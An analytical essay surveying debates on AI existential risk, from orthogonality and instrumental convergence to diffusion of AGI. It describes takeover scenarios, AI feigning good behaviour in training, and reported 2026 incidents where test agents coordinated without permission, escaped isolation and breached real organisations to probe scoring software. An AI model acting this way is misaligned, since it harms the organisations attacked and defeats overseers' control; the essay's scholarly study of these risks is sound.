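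An AI that has read much of the internet would not start where Alice did. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, although some knowledge passes between people through practice and may never be written down. But much of Bob's power comes from his place in society. He can own property, sign contracts and vote. If AIs can do none of these things and their owners keep whatever they earn, the AIs could make a lot of money without becoming powerful themselves.

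People can also easily overestimate what one very intelligent AI could achieve. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. To outdo a project like that, an AI would have to be better than the whole workforce, not just its cleverest member. For some problems, however, adding more people does not help. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of humanity at such problems.

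Grace's point about societies is weaker against Karnofsky, whose AIs would form a society of their own. Their ability to take power would then depend on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it they direct towards that goal. If only one in a thousand of his 300 million copies were working on a takeover, that would still be 300,000 copies, three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. However, they would have to work without the other copies or the owners noticing.

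Greater intelligence gives little advantage in tasks that people already do about as well as possible. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, and nobody will design a fork twice as good as the ones we have. Other tasks are too unpredictable for greater intelligence to help much. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A machine that measured today's weather a thousand times as accurately would gain only about 20 more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. If politics and war are similarly unpredictable, even a superintelligence could not rely on a plan with many steps.

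However, an AI only needs to be better than its opponents to win a contest, not perfect. A general who can see two days ahead has a large advantage over one who can see only one day ahead. But the opponents can improve too, especially if they also use AI. Grace imagines extremely capable AI prosecutors and defence lawyers facing each other, with the courts reaching much the same verdicts as before.

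Experiments also create bottlenecks. A medical researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait to see whether patients get better, so Grace expects AI to speed up medicine much less than some other sciences. An AI would face similar delays if it had to build and test a new weapon, though it might not need one.

### Could AI survive without us?

AI currently depends on people to mine its metals, run its power stations, build its chips and lay its cables. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve us, because it would need us as we need oxygen-producing plants. They think it would depend on us until machines ran the whole supply chain. That would take a long time, because robots are improving much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major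 step.

They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence leads to extinction, but it is less reassuring about AI, because it suggests that something can help cause a mass extinction without being more intelligent than the species that die.

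Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, tries to define exactly when AI would no longer need humans. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

At first the AIs would have to keep the power on and replace whatever broke. They could make more copies for a while by improving their software, but eventually they would need more hardware. That would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips on them and building data centers. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with any pollution they caused and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms. They would need to make scientific discoveries that people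 have never made.

Existing AI is a long way from this. At the beginning of 2026, Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models, could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She nevertheless thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Her main reason is that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulations or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Richards and colleagues expect the process to be long, so they disagree with Cotra mainly about how fast factories and robots can catch up with software.

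Until AI is self-sufficient, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. But this might not deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival or misjudged how much it needed us, and it wouldn't deter a person who used AI to commit mass murder. An AI might also keep people alive but control them, as a farmer controls the cows he depends on. Cotra accepts that AI could plausibly take over the world while it still relied on people for physical work.

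### How much damage would be enough?

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but he says they face hurdles that Bostrom's argument avoided. A slower rise gives everyone else more time to respond, so it is harder to show that any AI could gain control of the world.

It is also harder to show that a less powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's example is a 2021 argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more ordinary abilities such as hacking, influencing people, raising money and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad does not deny that an AI with these abilities could do serious harm, but he points out that even using every existing nuclear weapon in a deliberate attempt to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99%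 of the world's people would still leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, and they might eventually rebuild.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most persuasive as an argument about extinction. An AI that stayed in control might look for survivors and stop them from rebuilding, which a bomb cannot do after it goes off. The AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing many people, by keeping power permanently. Anyone arguing this would still have to explain how it would keep power for centuries, when human governments and armies have always eventually lost theirs.

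Thorstad adds that there is less reason to act now if the danger is decades away. Safety measures designed for today's AI may not work on whatever replaces it, and future people may be richer and better informed. This objection is much weaker for someone who shares Cotra's forecast.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses stories to illustrate how events involving AI could kill all or almost all humans. It sorts the stories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI. In three of the five categories, people intended the killing. Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities that we can work to avoid. A detailed story can show a way for something to happen, but each added detail makes that story less likely.

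### What AI can do now

Tests of current systems have begun to measure some of the abilities on Bostrom's list. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be due to chance. But even a 30% success rate is worrying, since an attacker that tried ten similar networks would have about a 97% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

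The test is good evidence that AI can carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the ones before it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that the danger also exists outside simulations. But taking over one network is far from having Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would require an AI to defeat the combined defences of the rest of the world. The owners of a real network can also disconnect it, restore their files from backups and fix the weakness that let the attacker in.

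In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI without a body could gain power by persuading people to act for it. However, persuading people to give away some money is much easier than persuading them to betray their country or hand over control of a power station. In real politics, other people and AIs would also be arguing for the opposite.

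The evidence from biology is less alarming. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, researchers tested whether access to AI models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out laboratory work, and found no significant improvement. But the trial was small, and would probably not have detected an increase in the success rate from 20% to 30%, for example.

The result fits Grace's point that some skills take practice, however good the instructions are. It provides little evidence about newer models, or about whether AI could help experienced biologists, who already have those skills. Even if AI made novices much better at laboratory work, causing a pandemic would take much more than that work, and causing one that nobody survived would take more still.

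## Whether AGI would have goals that conflict with ours

An AI able to overpower humanity would still need a reason to do so. A person could order it to attack, but in the standard catastrophe scenario the AI has harmful goals of its own. Bostrom combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence to argue that we should expect such goals.

### Any goal is possible

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at working out how to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. He argues that more or less any level of this skill "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently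 wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice.

The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, but it does not show that such a machine is likely to be unkind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating this modest claim as if it were a stronger one.

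Bostrom did offer one reason to expect strange goals, which was that a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. This was plausible in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal in code, because pi is much easier to define than welfare. It is less convincing for today's leading systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. It isn't obvious how a developer would train one to care only about pi.

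### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to get from "possible" to "likely". If almost any final goal would lead a superintelligence to threaten people, we don't need to know which goal it will have. He lists five things that would help with nearly any goal: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even if nobody programs it to protect itself, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

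Giving the AI a modest goal might not help. Suppose it wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them, since each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. If checking had no downside and there was nothing it would rather do, it would keep gathering resources for more checks. Goals can conflict even when they look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they have a reason to fight over the energy.

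Bostrom attached several qualifications that people often leave out. An agent might gain by changing its own goals, such as by becoming verifiably honest so that others will trust it. It might not want more intelligence if thinking takes too many resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent's equally powerful rivals might already have taken the resources it wanted, and Bostrom said that nobody fully understood how his reasoning applied to an agent with such rivals. The argument that an AI would acquire resources without limit is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so it partly depends on the disputed idea that one AI could get far ahead of all the others.

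An agent can also want power, but not enough to kill for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

The best-known philosophical objection to Bostrom's argument is that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because the first is about *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while the second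 is about *instrumental intelligence*, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a machine far beyond us in every mental ability should be able to do so too.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved program for playing Go. On the standard argument, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad, or that some things matter more than Go. A program that considers only the board is no danger to anyone. If it can reason beyond the game well enough to consider killing people, they see no reason why it couldn't also question whether winning matters.

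Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider such thoughts but would have no reason to act on them. An AI that wants only paperclips might wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It would have to compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better. It might switch in unusual cases, for instance if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered to preserve a mountain of them in return.

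This seems right about an agent with a single fixed goal. Someone who gives up a career to look after a sick parent is usually acting on something they already cared about, but a pure paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips. However, the reply assumes that such stable goals are possible, which Häggström admits makes it a little circular. An AI that had learned from human writing might have many conflicting aims, as people do, and reflection could then change what it did.

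*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues against the idea that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but the paper argues that an agent doesn't break this rule by abandoning a goal. Someone who no longer wants to be a pianist isn't irrational for not practising. If this is correct, a superintelligence could drop a harmful goal without being irrational. But the argument gives no reason to think that it would, or that its next goal would be better.

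Häggström accepts that Müller and Cannon's objection could succeed if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but does not rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10% and there is a 30% chance that the combination is true and would keep us safe, the risk falls to 7%.

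Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not keep us safe. Bostrom considered what would happen if morality consisted entirely of maximising pleasure. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Müller and Cannon are right that anyone who combines the prospect of superintelligence with the orthogonality thesis must also explain why a superintelligence would keep a harmful goal. But they do not show that superintelligence would be safe, and they accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

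### Does advanced AI have to pursue goals?

A paperclip maximiser scores every option by one standard and always picks the highest. Grace points out that no physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations would be impossibly long. She describes a range of systems that push towards some result without maximising it, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that buys research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

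Many useful systems might fall well short of the second kind. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge collection of reflexes, such as raising its hands to its waist whenever it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. The robot gets the house tidy, but it never looks for new ways to make it tidier and has no tendency to improve itself.

Companies have a reason to build AI that pursues goals, because otherwise a person has to do the planning. But if an AI that maximises a goal does harm whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, customers will prefer something less single-minded, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects companies to build AI that is more single-minded than would be best for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

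When she wrote this in 2022, she could cite systems that only converted an input into an output, such as a description into a picture. AI companies now run agents that carry out long tasks, so the market has moved towards goal-directed systems. But an agent that works on a program for hours does not necessarily try to maximise anything after finishing it.

Some people expect AI to turn itself into a maximiser, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. A bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replied that an agent which doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers has little to lose. Grace adds that attempts to become consistent can fail. For example, a machine might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a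 problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences will still be circular.

### What random desires would lead to

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test whether instrumental convergence is true. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia and assumed that we know nothing about her desires, so we should treat them as chosen at random from all possible desires.

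Let W be a complete way the world might turn out, D(W) how much Sia would like it, and P_A(W) the probability she gives it if she performs act A. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of A = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Σ means we add up the results for every W. Gallow treats the values of D(W) as independent random numbers with the same average. So, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, there is a 50% chance she prefers to seize it.

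With three or more options, some become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes has an expected utility that averages over all of them, and averages tend to fall near the middle. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.
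- She is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, she will certainly take the first prize. There are three possible results, and two of them involve keeping her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.
- She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, one on each of the following days. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits 90% of the time.

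Only the bias towards keeping desires matches anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow shows that wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing offers more possible choices later, so she is more likely to play.

The biases also raise the probability of certain acts, but not enough to make them likely. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" and does not by itself make catastrophe the default outcome.

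His result is less reassuring than it may seem. A 50% chance that an AI would want to seize a power station would be terrifying. In a real decision Sia would have a vast number of options, so each one might be unlikely, but the total danger would depend on how many would harm us.

The assumption of random desires is also unrealistic. If D(W) is an independent random number for each possible world, then knowing that Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help us predict whether she would like one with a million and one. The goals developers would train into a system, such as making a profit or writing working programs, have much more structure, and money and computers help with many of them. Gallow refutes the idea that we can predict an AI's behaviour while knowing nothing about its desires. He does not settle whether the goals that training tends to produce would lead an AI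 to seek power, and he says that answering this requires empirical work.

### Wanting power and wanting all of it

An AI might find power useful without trying to get it, or try to get some without trying to take over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

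Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Even most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and evidence for the weaker claims doesn't establish it.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described a superintelligence that divides the universe into regions and decides how to use the resources in each. If its goals don't depend on what happens in a region, it would be willing to use up that region's resources to further its goals elsewhere. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results about agents that learn from rewards, which Thorstad says concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.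 Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are not the same as seeking power over people.

Thorstad objects that the AI in such models is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. The models also include little about the people who design the AI. Turner and colleagues showed that someone could transform any desirable set of rewards into many undesirable ones, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Some of the threats in the models also have simple technical fixes.

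Some of the mathematicians' own claims have become more cautious. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* calls one of the connections its author had proved in an early set of results "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance of finding a general theorem.

The word "help" also raises a problem. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that leading philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal do not support the dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis. A more recent paper, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

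These criticisms show that the argument is incomplete, but not that AI would be safe. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing banks, but whether an AI would have anything similar is in dispute. To complete the argument for catastrophe, its proponents have to explain why training would leave an AI with too few scruples, or with scruples that fail when it matters.

### Can developers choose an AI's goals?

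In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on its training tasks. Nobody writes the system's goals, and nobody can reliably read them in the numbers afterwards. The system may therefore end up with a goal that coincided with good behaviour in training but later leads to different behaviour.

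Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and one result was a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People now use artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy, and contraception, which lets them have sex without leaving descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to acquire desires that are just as indirectly related to what it was trained to do. They think very few of the things a superintelligence might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and well, and that it would have the power to get what it wanted.

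The philosopher William MacAskill disagreed in a review. He accepted that developers would probably not give AI exactly the goals they intended, but denied that an imperfect match would necessarily lead to a takeover. He also thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because evolution had no plan, whereas developers can decide what to reward, test a system in many situations, and change the training when they dislike the result.

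Grace had made the related argument that an AI might be acceptable if its values were no further from ours than other people's are. We don't usually regard it as an existential catastrophe when other people's values shape the future. So we need to know how close developers can get to human values and how close they need to get, not only that they can't match them perfectly.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile. If someone wrote them down but forgot boredom, an AI might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave it out. If AI learned our values as well as it has learned what faces look like, it might get them nearly right.

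Grace recognises a weakness in the comparison with faces. We can judge a picture of a face by looking at it, but an AI could behave well in training either because it shares our values or because it wants people to release it. In the second case, its real values could be almost anything. More training examples, which would make an honest learner more accurate, might then only make the AI better at pretending.

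Yudkowsky and Soares argue persuasively that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good goals, but much less persuasively that the errors will almost always be fatal. Liking artificial sweeteners departs from what evolution favoured, but most people who like them also love their children, which evolution did favour.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Several recent incidents are relevant to this dispute. METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated while it tested their hacking ability. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

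This behavior looks more like a narrow training error than a lasting desire for power. Training rewards a system for scoring well, and a system that has learned to pursue high scores has a reason to find out how the scorer works. METR's finding gives no sign that the agents wanted to control Hugging Face for its own sake or had plans for after the test.

The incident is still a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because the agents pursued a harmless aim by gaining access to another company's computers. They also cooperated in large numbers without permission, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's worry that copies of an AI might work together against people. About 500 agents did not join in, so the tendency was far from universal.

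Other laboratories have had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The breaches are more worrying if the models recognised that the organisations were real and attacked them anyway. That would mean ignoring a limit on what they may do, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than mistaking a real company for part of an exercise.

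To tell a lasting goal from a narrow error, researchers could check whether the same aim appears in unrelated tasks, whether the system keeps pursuing it after the task ends, and whether it finds new methods when someone blocks the old ones. They can't settle all three questions from a single break-in during a test. A tendency that appears only when there is a score to improve should be easier to train away than one that appears everywhere.

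Some evidence suggests that developers can correct such faults. In OpenAI's own test for the kind of overreach seen in July, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a target without permission, although its predecessor often did. But the improvement may not last. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

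Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, a "low" rating for misalignment. The rating is the company's judgement of its own product and covers only one model. It is evidence against the view that today's training methods always produce dangerous goals, but weak evidence about the goals of a much more capable successor.

In a study from August 2026, automated AI researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were given. If AI can help correct other AI, safety research might keep pace with AI's abilities even when progress is fast. However, mitigating a failure means making it less frequent or less severe, which may not be enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. The automated researchers also knew which failures to look for, whereas an AI that hid its real goals would first have to be caught.

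## How AGI's effects would spread through the economy and institutions

A new AI model changes very little on the day its developers finish it. Somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people have to buy it, learn to use it and change the way they work. Economists call this spread into use *diffusion*. If diffusion is slow, AGI could exist for decades before it caused any drastic change, and people would have time to deal with its dangers as they appeared.

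The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to happen. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Although they call AI "normal", they think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. But they deny that the effects would arrive suddenly once AI reached a certain level of ability.

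### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither a clear sign of success nor such an immediate effect from AGI. They think that if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

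They argue that AI has to pass through several stages before it affects society, and that each has its own obstacles. Narayanan set out four stages in a talk at the World Bank:

| Stage | Example | Way to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Development of products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Making the product reliable enough for real work |
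| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and worries about safety |
| Adaptation by society | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it transformed the world because it continued for decades. Sometimes the later stages hardly happen at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

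People want some of the obstacles that limit what AI can do. However capable an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on human beings. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than the system itself. Laboratory tests therefore couldn't confirm that a system meets the definition.

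They make a similar point about catastrophe by distinguishing AI's *capability*, how well it solves the tasks people give it, from its *power*, how much it can change its surroundings. They think we can always decide how much power to give a system, whatever its capability, and that companies have strong business reasons not to release AI without proper oversight. On this view, people could stay in control even after AGI is developed.

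The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it is less firm than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because some capabilities bring power with them. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers because they were good at hacking, not because anyone gave them access. OpenAI should have built a better enclosure, but this means that our choice about how much power AI has depends on whether we can build enclosures that hold.

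Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so secrets soon get out. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A lead that short matters little if the technology takes decades to spread. This argument relies on the case against an intelligence explosion, during which even a short lead could matter a great deal.

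### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed out that courts, insurers and hospitals still make predictions about people with simple statistical methods that are decades old. The AI Futures Project objects that they look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive users set the pace. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its owners briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it for facts.

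People can also use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adopt them. A hospital may spend years choosing and installing an approved tool for diagnosing sepsis, but a doctor can describe a patient to ChatGPT during a coffee break. People can use a chatbot much as they would a junior colleague, so they don't have to redesign their work first.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, it matters little whether most firms adopt AI slowly, because the important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and already use their own models for research. If this research produced a superintelligence, it could help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. This last argument assumes that an intelligence explosion has already happened, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that one will. The point about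 which users matter doesn't need that assumption, because a single reckless company or army can do harm while others are still deciding whether to adopt AI.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers had to make each version safe before they could test it more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project argues that the delay comes from how much data today's AI needs, not from driving itself, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager might avoid much of the delay. This seems right about driving, but faster learning would not shorten a drug trial.

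Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the best possible performance. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to put the limit there, since new human champions keep breaking old records. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers. This counts against the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity is a very mild way of acting against one's own interests.

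### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The essay describes "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud". Such a system would learn, adapt to new situations, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and it would do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

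Both camps broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the work that people still do limits the overall pace of change. Both camps also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it within the next decade. It would be better than humans at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no other work to move to.

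So the dispute about consequences is largely about feasibility. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger. They think such a system would have to learn from the world, which would slow it down, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* and signed the essay gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. If someone proved those three right about feasibility, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their main reason for expecting gradual change. But a company could call a much weaker system AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor could treat that announcement as unimportant without contradicting themselves.

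High test scores can't show which camp is right. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is therefore consistent with both views. The camps disagree about how far an AI with such scores is from being useful in real jobs.

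Kapoor and colleagues also write in the joint essay that alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, is unsolved. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They add that a rapid, secret rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the AI Futures Project about what would keep an advanced AI under control. In an earlier guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. They give the example of email companies, which protect people from fraud by filtering messages, without reforming the fraudsters. The AI Futures Project replies that such defences work against ordinary criminals but not against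 a foreign intelligence service. The CIA, it notes, has excellent computer security and still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. How well the spy comparison fits depends on how capable the AI becomes. Filters and audits may be enough for a system that makes clumsy mistakes, but a system that could find the gaps in every audit would be safe only if its goals didn't lead it to exploit them.

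### How far AI has spread

The two camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Most of the other uses in the survey were less serious, such as transcribing dictated notes.

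Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a technology is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. The low initial use supports their view that people are slow to change their habits, but the later rise shows that a company can sometimes remove this obstacle with one change to its product.

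More recently, the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach 90% in about 11 years. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion, it will get there in less than five. Neither calculation accounts for how much the firms use AI or what they gain from it.

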